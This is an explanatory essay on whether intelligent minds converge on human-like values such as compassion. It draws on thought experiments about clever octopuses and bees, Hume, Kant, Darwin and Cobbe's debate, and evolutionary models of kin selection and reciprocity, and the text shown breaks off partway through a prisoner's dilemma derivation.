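# Whether advanced minds converge on human-like values: the arguments and the evidence from animals and humans

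## What it would mean for minds to converge on values

Value convergence is the claim that minds with different starting points come to hold similar final values. A final value is something a mind wants for its own sake, as many parents want their children to be happy. For compassion, the claim is that a creature that became intelligent enough would come to care about the suffering of others, whatever it cared about before. The opposing view is that a mind's values depend on how it is built and on what its ancestors needed, and that more intelligence only makes it better at getting what it already wants. Philosophers have argued over versions of this question since the eighteenth century. Biologists and psychologists later added evidence from animals and people, and the dispute now extends to artificial minds.

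Octopuses make a good test case because they are clever and only very distantly related to humans. Dolphins, chimpanzees and elephants are vertebrates, as humans are, so their intelligence may resemble human intelligence simply because of shared ancestry. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived 500 to 600 million years ago, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010). In that article, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that octopuses let people ask which features of a mind to expect wherever intelligence arises and which are unique to humans.

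Suppose one lineage of octopuses keeps getting cleverer until its members can predict and plan as well as any human. Their way of life is not a promising starting point for compassion. Many octopus and squid species live short, largely solitary lives and die after breeding once, and some eat their own kind, as Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) note in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. They compared 79 species of cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Species from shallower water and from the sea floor had larger brains, while measures of sociality were unrelated to brain size. The team does not treat these correlations as proof of cause, but they fit the idea that a big brain can evolve without much company.

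An intelligent descendant of such animals might be a skilled hunter and engineer with no interest in others' pain. But perhaps no lineage develops engineering without long childhoods and teachers, and an animal that depends on companions for years may well come to care about them. Whether the descendant would care depends on how its lineage evolved and on what "care" means, which needs to be clarified first.

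### Wanting, knowing and caring

An instrumental goal is something a mind wants because it helps to get something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) shows how to tell intrinsic from extrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. The questions eventually have to stop at something good in its own right. The convergence debate is about what minds want rather than what is good, and a mind can want something terrible for its own sake, but wants form the same kind of chain. Two minds may share all their instrumental goals, differ only in what they want for its own sake, and behave alike for years.

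Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If the term also included wisdom or good character, convergence would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about actual minds, such as those of octopuses.

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) argues that intelligence is not a single quantity measurable across species, because what an animal knows depends on how its body senses and explores the world. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring by itself. If this argument is right, "as clever as a human" has no exact meaning for an octopus. The thought experiment can still be posed more loosely, about an octopus that foresees and plans well enough to do particular things that humans do.

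Their argument also bears on a mind's architecture, meaning the inherited or designed structure that determines what the mind finds rewarding and how it learns, as distinct from what it knows. Octopuses are a clear example. Their parental behaviour depends on a single organ, the optic gland, which also makes a brooding octopus stop eating. The review *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* reports that an octopus whose optic gland is removed lives longer and no longer looks after its eggs. The operation removes the octopus's motivation to care for its eggs, but presumably none of its knowledge about them.

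Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action that benefits another, whatever the motive. Compassion is a motive, a concern for another's suffering that moves one to relieve it. *Pity and compassion as social virtues* divides compassion into recognition that someone is suffering, distress at their suffering, and an impulse to help. A mind can have some of these without the others, which is why the word "empathy" causes so much confusion in this debate.

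People use "empathy" for at least two abilities. Perspective-taking is working out what another feels, wants or believes, and affective empathy is sharing some of that feeling. A torturer needs perspective-taking to know what his victim fears and how close the victim is to giving in, but affective empathy would only get in his way. Psychopaths come fairly close to this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* describes research in which they respond poorly to fearful and sad faces but show no comparable weakness in perspective-taking. The findings on psychopathy are mixed, and some researchers blame psychopaths' general coldness, or their bad judgement about their own interests, rather than a specific lack of empathy.

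Even affective empathy is not enough for compassion. A newborn cries when another baby cries, probably without distinguishing the other baby's distress from its own. An adult who sees an accident may feel dreadful and hurry away, because leaving relieves the feeling just as effectively as helping would. On the other hand, a fairly detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to produce concern.

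Perspective-taking is a kind of prediction, so we should expect more intelligent social animals to be better at it. Whether any human-like values develop alongside it is an open question.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that intelligent minds converge may mean any of the following.

1. Shared means: minds with different final values adopt the same instrumental goals, because some things, such as staying alive and having allies, are useful for almost any purpose.
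2. Shared selection pressures: evolution produces similar motives in social species, because living in groups poses similar problems.
3. Reasoning: clear thinking leads any mind to the same final values, whatever it wanted at the start.
4. Learning from humans: minds that learn from humans take on human values.

Real octopuses already hunt with fish in ways that resemble human cooperation but don't require the octopus to care how the fish feel. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* describes groups in which goatfish range about and locate prey, while the octopus chooses among the places they find and tries to make the catch. Both can eat better as a result, and the octopus acts against partners that put in less effort. Humans also divide labour and deal with slackers, so two very different minds seem to agree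 on these points.

Suppose the clever descendants have the same habits on a larger scale. They trade with humans, keep their promises and punish cheats, all because this gets them more crabs. The claim about shared means holds for them. The reasoning claim fails if they have also followed every argument for kindness, found no mistake in their own thinking, and still want only crabs. The evolutionary claim might be true of every social species on Earth and still not apply to them, because their ancestors lived alone. If an octopus learned from humans by growing up in a household, it might come to share the family's values, or it might learn them only as facts about what the family will reward.

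Of the four, only the reasoning claim implies that every possible mind would share final values, which makes it hard to defend. It often accompanies moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Realism alone does not establish the reasoning claim. An octopus could accept as true that cruelty is wrong and still be unmoved, so a defender also has to explain why knowing the truth would change what the octopus wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was. It contradicts the reasoning claim but not the other three.

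Convergence would not necessarily be good. Humans everywhere appear to favour their own group. If living in groups tends to produce that motive, social species would converge on it along with whatever kindness they share, and outsiders would have reason to worry.

### Inherited or evolved twice

Animals are the obvious place to look for evidence, but it can be hard to tell why two species share a trait. They may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or it may have evolved independently in separate lineages that faced similar problems, which is called convergent evolution. Wings are the standard example of convergence. A bat's wing consists of lengthened fingers, a bird's is a modified forelimb, and an insect's grows out of its outer skeleton, so biologists can see that flight evolved more than once.

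It is harder to see how minds are built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives a promising case of convergence. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, so that they don't dig up worms that will have gone bad. Cuttlefish seem to remember their meals in a similar way. The two lineages split more than 550 million years ago, so if both have this kind of memory, it may well have evolved separately in each in response to an unreliable food supply.

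Apes, by contrast, are close relatives of humans, so their kindness may have the same origin as ours. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, and primates separated from other mammals around 85 million years ago, according to Nautilus' *Another path to intelligence*. If ten species of mammal help their companions, helping might have evolved ten separate times, or it might equally have evolved once in an ancestor they share. If it evolved only once, it gives almost no guide to what a mind without that ancestor would do.

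The philosopher Paul Griffiths thinks convergence is the harder of the two to establish, even in principle, because a researcher must show that both lineages faced the same problem. But animals and their surroundings shape each other as they evolve, and what counts as the same problem depends on how the animal develops and what resources it has. For complex mental traits, researchers usually know little about either.

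Octopuses may not be a clean test of convergence. *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus* (Edsinger and Dölen, 2018) reports that octopuses became more sociable when given MDMA (ecstasy). It also reports that octopuses and humans share the site where the drug binds to a protein that transports serotonin, a signalling chemical in the brain. Edsinger and Dölen take this to mean that some of the biology behind sociability is older than the split between the two lineages. If they are right, a super-octopus's friendliness would come partly from ancestry it shares with humans.

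The behavioural evidence from the octopus drug study is weak. A commentary by Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) noted that the main experiment used four animals and had no placebo group. The published paper did not disclose that the baseline figures for three of the four came from an earlier experiment. The octopuses might simply have grown used to a neighbour in a plastic cage. These problems don't affect the evidence of genetic similarity. Even without the drug study, no animal species is a wholly independent trial, because all known animals share ancestors.

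### People, species and a single mind over time

Evidence from humans can also be misread. Even if cleverer people turn out to be kinder on average, it does not follow that cleverer species are kinder.

A pattern within one species may not hold across species. In *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, da Silva (2026) calculated that across dog breeds, every extra 10 kilograms of body weight goes with a life about 0.87 years shorter. Yet larger species of mammal generally live longer than smaller ones. Da Silva argues that large species have had time to evolve strong defences against cancer, while breeders made some dogs big too recently for their defences to catch up. Similarly, even if more intelligent people tend to be kinder, the same could be untrue across different kinds of minds. Humans share most of their mental architecture, so the link might depend on something that all humans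 have and an octopus lacks.

The general problem is called Simpson's paradox. A relationship that holds across a whole population can reverse within the groups that compose it. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) extends the warning to changes within one person. Children with higher IQs tend to drink more alcohol in later life, but drinking does not raise a person's intelligence, and research cited in the paper suggests that drinking lowers it. The reasoning claim is about what happens to a mind as it thinks better, and a survey that compares people of different intelligence at a single time does not observe that change.

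Barton and Barrett criticise researchers who treat differences in intelligence between people as parallel to differences between species. Comparing species directly also has problems. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* warns that such comparisons often reduce each species to an average, that the effects of ancestry and habitat are hard to remove, and that results can change a great deal with the choice of variables.

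### What a helpful act leaves open

Even if all of that goes well and a researcher finds an unrelated, intelligent species whose members help each other, their motive is still unknown. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent years studying this problem with human volunteers. In one design, volunteers watched someone receive what looked like electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson varied how much empathic concern they felt, for instance by asking some to imagine the other person's feelings, and how easily they could leave. People who help only to end their own discomfort should leave when it is easy to do so, but volunteers with high concern still tended to help.

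The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impressive but not conclusive. A selfish volunteer might stay to avoid bad memories later. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators proposed that empathy blurs the line between self and other, so the helper is in a sense helping himself. Batson has answers to these proposals and has at least made genuine altruism in humans a serious hypothesis.

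Animals cannot report their feelings, and human observers readily attribute feelings to them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, as fighting or chasing one another. An animal that frees a trapped companion might feel concern, or might have learned that the act brings a reward. Philosophers dispute whether the reward explanation should be the default, and Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that sceptics must justify treating it as one. Changing the conditions, as Batson did, is more useful than choosing a default. Researchers can remove the reward, or give the animal a way to leave, and see whether it still helps.

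## Hume, Kant and Darwin's bees, 1739 to 1874

Whether clear thinking could give every mind the same final values depends partly on whether thinking alone can make anyone want anything. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it cannot, but Immanuel Kant argued in the 1780s that it can, and that the moral law therefore binds every rational being, human or not. Charles Darwin later asked what would happen if a bee became as intelligent as a person, and two moral philosophers disagreed with his answer.

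### Hume: reasoning needs a desire

Hume argued that neither of the two kinds of reasoning he recognised can produce an impulse to act. The first works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total would not move him if he didn't. The second traces causes and effects, and so shows which things will bring pleasure or pain. But learning that one thing causes another will not move someone who cares about neither. Hume added that only an impulse can oppose an impulse, so reason alone also cannot hold back a passion (his word for desires and emotions in general).

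Hume also had an argument about truth. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion, according to Hume, represents nothing. Being angry is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot conflict with the facts. People call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a mistake about what exists or about what will bring something about. A man who wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop wanting it when he learns that it won't. Where there is no mistake, reasoning has nothing to correct. This is why Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He added that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. He meant that reasoning alone could not condemn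 either preference, not that people should be selfish.

People often feel that reason is restraining them, for instance when they turn down another drink. Hume thought that some passions, such as kindness to children and a general wish for one's own good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

The Humean theory of motivation grew out of these arguments. It holds that an action needs both a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will help bring it about, and that no belief can produce a new final value by itself. Two people may both believe that a rope would save a drowning child. The one who wants the child to live throws it, and the other may not. Later philosophers explained the difference between belief and desire with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A shopper whose basket does not match his shopping list should change the basket's contents,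 but a detective who follows him and lists the wrong items should change the list. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's, so it seems possible to have all the right beliefs and any desires whatever.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires result from deliberation. Someone who realises that he will need money next year may come to want to save because he sees a reason to. He has a desire when he acts, as Hume's followers require, but it need not have existed before he saw the reason. A Humean will answer that the person already wanted his future self to do well. This disagreement is hard to settle by watching people, because a Humean can always suppose another background desire. If Nagel is right, though, a mind could acquire a new final value by recognising a reason for it.

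Hume thought people caught one another's feelings and so were not naturally indifferent to each other. He called this process sympathy, and it is close to what psychologists now call affective empathy. In his account, a person notices the outward signs of a feeling, such as a groan, and forms an idea of the feeling behind it. Everyone has a vivid sense of himself, and because the sufferer resembles him, some of that vividness passes to the idea until it becomes the feeling itself. Hume compared people to strings tuned alike, where the movement of one spreads to the others. He believed animals also caught feelings from each other.

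A creature very unlike us might have no such mechanism, and then it would have no sympathy to guide its reasoning. Hume came close to saying this in a 1740 letter to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson. He wrote that morality would be the same for all rational beings if it came from reason. But he and Hutcheson both thought it came from sentiment, and Hume argued that only experience could show whether other beings had the same sentiments, and that nobody had any experience of superior beings.

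### Kant: a law for every rational being

Kant thought this got morality wrong. He wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the rule against lying applies to all rational beings, not only to humans. He concluded that the rule could not be based on something peculiar to human nature, such as sympathy, and looked for its basis in rational agency itself.

1. Everything in nature follows laws, but a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. It acts on principles, which Kant called maxims, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay".
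2. Some requirements of reason depend on what the being wants. If it wants an end, it must take the necessary means or give up the end.
3. Moral requirements cannot depend on wants in this way, because wants vary from one being to another and moral requirements hold for all of them.
4. Without wants to give a requirement its content, only the form of a law remains, which is that it holds for everyone.
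5. A rational being must therefore act only on maxims that it could at the same time will to be laws for everyone.

In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everybody did the same, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get the loan, so he cannot will his maxim as a universal law. Another example, closer to compassion, is a comfortable man who decides to leave others to their troubles. Kant admitted that the human race could survive if everyone did so, but he argued that the man cannot will this as a universal law, because he will sometimes need help himself.

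The helping example seems to depend on what the man needs. Henry Sidgwick objected that someone might be so independent that he would rather endure any hardship than accept help. A solitary octopus might sincerely will a world without helpers. Kant had another argument that does not rely on needing help. He argued that a rational being regards its own existence as an end in itself, that every other rational being does so on the same ground, and that each must therefore treat the others as ends and never merely as means. Critics doubt that mattering to myself commits me to treating you as if you matter too. They also question the fourth step in the list, because a mind that has set its wants aside might conclude that nothing binds it.

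Kant also had to explain how a law of pure reason could move anyone. He answered that awareness of the law produces a distinct feeling, respect. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he imagined a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Kant took this to show that duty can outweigh even the love of life. Hume could have said that the man has a calm, strong desire not to betray the innocent, and the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

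Kant's argument, if it succeeds, shows that the moral law binds clever beings, but they could know the law and still break it. A being could also be intelligent, in the sense of being skilled at finding means to ends, without knowing the law at all. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant allowed that the most rational being in the world might reason very well about how to satisfy its inclinations without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. And a being that did obey the law might feel no compassion. Kant described a man, cold by temperament, who helps people purely from duty, and he thought this showed the man's moral worth especially clearly.

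As a young man Kant had speculated more freely. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he supposed that matter was finer, and minds quicker, on planets further from the Sun. The inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn might be too wise to sin, and those nearest the Sun too dull to be responsible for what they did. Only on Earth, and possibly Mars, would creatures be both capable of sin and responsible for it. In this scheme virtue rises with intelligence, but both depend on what a creature is made of, and Kant had no evidence for any of it.

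### Darwin's intelligent bees

Darwin read some Kant on the recommendation of Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish moral philosopher and campaigner whose own work drew heavily on Kant. In a letter to her that the Darwin Correspondence Project dates to about 1870, he joked about the contrast between Kant, a great philosopher "looking exclusively into his own mind", and himself, "a degraded wretch" looking at the moral sense from outside, through apes and "savages".

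Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, second edition 1874), thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and do things for them, though only within its own group. Hunger and anger pass, and an animal that has satisfied them cannot easily recall how strong they were, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal that keeps thinking over its past will therefore be dissatisfied with itself when it notices that it followed a brief desire instead of a lasting instinct. Once the animals have language, the group can express how it wants its members to behave, and sympathy makes each member care about the others' approval. Habit then strengthens all of these tendencies.

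In Darwin's account, an animal must already have social instincts, because intelligence alone does not make it care about others. His claim would not cover an intelligent octopus, unless brooding eggs counts as parental affection, which he included among the social instincts.

Darwin also did not expect every conscience to approve of the same things. He denied that a clever social animal would acquire "exactly the same moral sense as ours", and compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different objects. His extreme example was the beehive, where workers kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their fertile daughters. If people grew up under precisely the same conditions, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think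 of interfering. He explained the killing by its benefit to the hive, long before biologists calculated how closely bees in a hive are related. He thought an intelligent bee would still have a conscience. If she spared her brother on a passing impulse, she would presumably feel guilty afterwards.

Darwin's example is ambiguous because, as Lillehammer notes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* (2010), it does not separate an individual's outward circumstances from its inner make-up. A human raised in a hive would still have a human mind, while a bee with human-level intellect would keep a bee's motives. Darwin moves from one case to the other within a few sentences, but his argument is much stronger for the bee.

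### Cobbe's objection

Cobbe replied in April 1871 with an essay called "Darwinism in Morals", which Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022). She thought that moral principles resemble the axioms of geometry, which people can know without experience but cannot apply without measuring something. We can prove that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but a surveyor has to find out whether a particular field is such a triangle. Similarly, we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, but we have to learn from experience what our neighbour needs. She therefore did not claim that the same acts are right everywhere. There would be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food, and immortals could not murder one another.

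If Darwin had meant only this, Cobbe would not have objected. But she could not see how any version of benevolence would cover worker bees killing drones. She took him to mean that the principles themselves might have been reversed, so that conscience corresponds to nothing outside our minds. On that view, conscience would be a "provincial prejudice" of this little world, and better-informed people on Mars might smile at it. She feared that virtue would not survive if people came to believe this.

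Cobbe accepted that bad consequences would not make Darwin's theory false, so she also offered evidence. She wrote that some peoples had killed infant girls or old people for thousands of years because they found it useful, yet nobody had reported that they felt it was a sacred duty. If usefulness turned into conscience over time, these peoples should have come to feel that the killing was a duty. The test was reasonable, but she had only second-hand reports from travellers, who may not have asked whether people felt this way.

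Her other evidence was remorse. In her example, a man at sea who accidentally causes a friend's death while trying eagerly to save him will feel deep regret. If he had instead held back help out of jealousy, he might regret the death less, but he would feel remorse for the rest of his life. Cobbe thought that Darwin's contest between lasting and passing instincts could explain at most a kind of pity, not remorse. She also doubted that goodwill returns by itself once anger has passed, because people tend to dislike those they have injured. In her view, Darwin had theorised "as if the world were made of Darwins". This is a good objection to his psychology of guilt but a weaker one to the bee example, which requires only that a social creature can disapprove of its own conduct and that its disapproval depends on its instincts.

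Darwin first answered through his wife, in the letter *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe* of 14 April 1871. He suggested that even in an intelligent bee, the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would "hold sovereign sway". If the principle is stated that generally, humans and bees share it and differ only in how they apply it, which is close to what Cobbe wanted. But her principle was love of one's neighbour, which would include the drone, while a rule that serves the hive can allow drones to be killed.

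### Sidgwick's milder bee

Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, reviewed Cobbe's essays in *The Academy* in June 1872. As Stone explains, he thought she had misunderstood Darwin, and that Darwin was only making the harmless point that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But he did not fully accept the bee example. When a hive had too many members, he wrote, "a superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution". Presumably he meant that a bee clever enough to have a conscience could also find a way to keep the hive's numbers down without killing.

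Darwin answered in the second edition of *The Descent of Man*. He wrote that humans, judging by the habits of "many or most savages", deal with the same problem by female infanticide, polyandry (one woman having several husbands) and promiscuity, so he doubted that a bee's method would be any milder. He also told Cobbe that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of their community, and hoped that few people's belief in the permanence of virtue was as fragile as hers.

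Darwin's infanticide reply is a good answer to Sidgwick's "we may feel sure", because humans are the most intelligent animals known and their intelligence had not prevented them from killing infants. It is weaker as a forecast, because many societies had condemned infanticide by 1874, and Sidgwick could say that the bee, too, would eventually reject such killing. Lillehammer finds another difficulty. Darwin had just defended the bees' killings as good for the community. Unless he could show that infanticide was bad for the communities that practised it, the same defence would apply to infanticide, which he probably would not have wanted.

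Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, gives a reason to expect mildness. He held that certain principles are self-evident on reflection, including that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view… of the Universe". A bee who saw this would have to give a drone's good as much weight as her own. She might still conclude that some drones had to die, but she would want to avoid it if she could. Yet Sidgwick found it equally self-evident that one ought to aim at one's own good, and he could not show which principle should take priority when the two conflict. He admitted that non-rational impulses would have to decide such cases. A bee's impulses would be those that evolved in bees, so her choice might depend on her ancestry even if Sidgwick was right.

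### What a more intelligent bee would do

Darwin's theory predicts that an intelligent worker bee would go on killing her brothers and think it right. Sidgwick expected her to look for a gentler method. Cobbe thought that a bee without a moral sense is no more to blame for killing than a flood is, but that a bee that truly acquired one would recognise the killing as wrong, even if she went on doing it.

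Hume and Kant did not discuss the case, but their theories apply to it. On Hume's theory, the worker bee's conduct would depend on whether she could share any of a drone's feelings. If she couldn't, greater intelligence would only make her better at killing drones. Kant's theory would require her to respect the drone if both were rational in Kant's full sense. If only the worker were rational, she would owe the drone nothing directly, because Kant thought that we have direct duties only to rational beings.

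The hard case is a bee who has made no factual mistake, has considered every argument, and still sees nothing wrong with killing drones. Hume and Darwin can easily account for her. Cobbe and Sidgwick must say that she has failed to see something, as a person might fail to see that a proof in geometry is valid. But a geometer can show that person where he went wrong, and it is much less clear what Cobbe and Sidgwick could show the bee, other than that she disagrees with them.

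In 1876 Sidgwick took up the related question of whether an evolved conscience deserves any trust. He argued that if a long history of development discredited conscience, it would discredit every human faculty, including the ability to do mathematics. Lillehammer thinks this reply misses the worry raised by Darwin's bees, that evolution could easily have produced a conscience with very different contents. He thinks beliefs about simple arithmetic, by contrast, would probably be much the same in any creature that had to find its way around the world. Philosophers returned to this problem in the late twentieth century.

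### How far sympathy could spread

Darwin defended his view again in 1874, against the American minister Francis Ellingwood Abbot. According to the historian Greg Priest, Abbot admired the theory but argued that all moral beings would arrive at the same principles. In his reply, *To F. E. Abbot*, Darwin wrote that he could not see how morality was "objective & universal". Social animals must not habitually kill each other, and mothers must protect their young, or the species could not live in society. But he thought these obligations were instinctive and would differ somewhat between species. He did not see why they should become universal just because an animal began to approve or disapprove of its own conduct. William James, who later read the letters at the request of Darwin's sons, thought Darwin's position was sounder than Abbot's.

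The reply still allows for some convergence. If no species can live socially without limits on killing and some care for the young, then all social species should share at least these, even if their other values differ. This convergence comes from the demands of group life, not from reasoning.

Darwin did expect reasoning to widen human sympathy. Sympathy in animals stops at the edge of the group, but he wrote in *The Descent of Man* that as tribes joined into larger communities, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that he ought to extend his sympathies to the whole nation. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep them from reaching people of all nations and races. Lillehammer notes that Darwin also thought sympathy would probably extend to all sentient beings. This is consistent with what he said about the bees, because on his account human reasoning widens a sympathy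 that people already have. Reasoning might likewise lead an intelligent bee to extend her loyalty from her own hive to all hives, without giving her any reason to spare the drones.

Cobbe also believed that sympathy had widened, but she thought Darwin had credited early humans with too much of it. In an essay of 1874 she argued that early people often felt pleasure at another's pain, which she called heteropathy. In her account, this gave way to aversion and then to sympathy, which spread from the tribe to the nation, to humanity and at last to all sentient creatures. She gave most of the credit to religion, and to Christianity above all. If she was right, each generation has to learn compassion afresh, and a species could become very clever without it. Neither her history nor Darwin's is good evidence of why sympathy widened, because hers relied on ranking cultures with Christian ones at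 the top, and his used living "savages" as a stand-in for early humans.

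## Evolutionary theories of helping and Singer's expanding circle, 1964 to 1985

Darwin explained the killing of drones by its benefit to the hive, but he knew that explanations of this kind were incomplete. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the bravest men would on average die in larger numbers than other men, and so leave fewer children to inherit their courage. The same problem arises for any animal that reduces its own chances of surviving or reproducing by helping others. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), gives the example of wolves that spare a beaten rival. If other wolves kill their rivals, the killers should take over after enough fights, even if sparing rivals is better for the species.

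From the 1960s, biologists explained how natural selection could favour helping between relatives and between partners who meet repeatedly. Singer accepted both explanations and argued that reasoning then leads people to extend their concern to strangers and eventually to other species.

### Hamilton's rule

Relatives carry copies of the same genes, and William Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, built a mathematical model on that fact. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread even if the helper has fewer young as a result, provided that the sister has enough extra young who carry the gene. Hamilton's rule, as biologists now write it, is that helping spreads when

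rb > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the other animal gains, both counted in surviving offspring. Their relatedness, r, is the share of the helper's genes that the other animal also carries through common descent. In humans r is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a niece and 1/8 for a first cousin. A gene for giving up one's life would therefore become neither more nor less common if the sacrifice saved two siblings, four nieces or eight cousins.

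Animals need not calculate any of this. Adult zebras defend any calf in the herd, but adult wildebeest do not. Singer suggests this is because zebras live in family groups, while wildebeest mix with other groups. A male langur monkey that takes over a group of females kills their infants, which are not his, and is later a better father to his own. Singer also points out that biologists who call genes "selfish" are describing effects, not motives, so a parent whose care spreads her genes may be thinking only of the child.

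Nowak and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of eusociality*, argued that ordinary models of natural selection explain insect societies better than Hamilton's rule does. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply defending Hamilton's approach. Neither side denies that many animals favour their kin.

### A honeybee and her nephews

A honeybee queen's fertilised eggs become females and her unfertilised eggs become males, called drones, so a drone has a mother but no father. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which would also become drones. How closely a worker is related to a young drone depends on who laid the egg.

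Half of a worker's genes come from her mother, and her brother carries each of those with a probability of 1/2. He has none of her father's genes, so her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Full sisters are much more closely related, because a drone has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. They share the whole paternal half and, on average, half of the maternal half, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A son receives half of his mother's genes, so a worker's relatedness to a full sister's son is 3/8. Half-sisters with different fathers share only 1/4, so her relatedness to a half-sister's son is 1/8.

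| Who laid the male egg | Worker's relatedness to the male |
|---|---|
| The worker herself | 1/2 |
| Her full sister | 3/8 |
| The queen | 1/4 |
| Her half-sister | 1/8 |

Suppose the queen has mated with n males, each of which fathers an equal share of the workers. One in n of a worker's sisters is then a full sister, and her average relatedness to the other workers' sons is

(1/n)(3/8) + (1 − 1/n)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

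If the queen mates with one male, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to a brother. If she mates with two, both figures are 0.25. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and with ten fathers the average relatedness to another worker's son falls to 0.15. A worker that destroys another worker's egg, so that the colony rears one of the queen's sons instead, therefore replaces a male related to her by 0.15 with one related by 0.25.

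The biologist Francis Ratnieks predicted in 1988 that honeybee workers would police one another's egg-laying. Experiments published the next year found that workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Only about one drone in a thousand is a worker's son. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* estimates that 99.9 per cent of workers do not try to lay eggs, and describes worker insects as to some degree oppressed. According to lecture slides from the University of Sussex, a queen could not police a colony of up to 50,000 alone, but the workers can because there are so many of them.

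Relatedness may not be the whole explanation. Workers that lay eggs may do less work, so policing could also benefit the colony by keeping it efficient. Some bumblebee workers destroy each other's eggs even though their queen usually mates only once, probably because they are competing to lay. Still, biologists derived the honeybee prediction from the theory before anyone had seen the behaviour, which is better evidence for the theory than an explanation made up afterwards.

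Suppose, as Darwin did, that such bees became as intelligent as people and kept their social instincts. If relatedness alone had shaped those instincts, workers whose queen had mated once would favour their sisters' sons over their own brothers. They might be horrified at killing a nephew, while workers whose queen had mated with ten males might think it a duty. The two kinds of bee could be equally intelligent and know the same facts, yet their consciences would differ because their queens had mated with different numbers of males. Each worker would also be more closely related to her own son than to any other drone, so she might well be tempted to break the rule she enforced on everyone else.

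The eviction of drones in autumn, which is closer to Darwin's own example, also fits the rule. A brother's relatedness is still 1/4, but a drone that has missed the mating season will have no offspring however well his sisters feed him. So b is close to zero, while the honey he eats is a real cost.

### Returning favours

Relatedness cannot explain why unrelated monkeys groom each other. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that an individual can gain overall from doing a favour that takes effort or involves risk if the recipient returns it later. Singer illustrates this with a rescue in which the rescuer has a 5 per cent risk of drowning, and the person in difficulty has a 50 per cent risk of dying without help and a 5 per cent risk with it. If someone saves a stranger and the stranger later saves them, the first rescuer has run two risks of 5 per cent instead of one of 50 per cent.

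But a cheat who accepts help and never gives it does better still. Singer concludes that reciprocity requires animals to recognise individuals and remember how they behaved, and that it is more likely in species with long lives and small, stable groups. He derives much of human morality from such habits. A person who spends an hour picking lice from someone's head and gets ten careless minutes in return has a reason to think about what counts as a fair exchange. Gratitude, and anger at cheats, would help keep the exchange going.

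The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 (R) if both cooperate and 1 (P) if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 (T), and the cooperator gets 0 (S). In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have received by cooperating.

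Repetition changes this. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the two will meet again, and suppose that one player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Against such a partner, cooperating throughout earns

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

and defecting throughout earns

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

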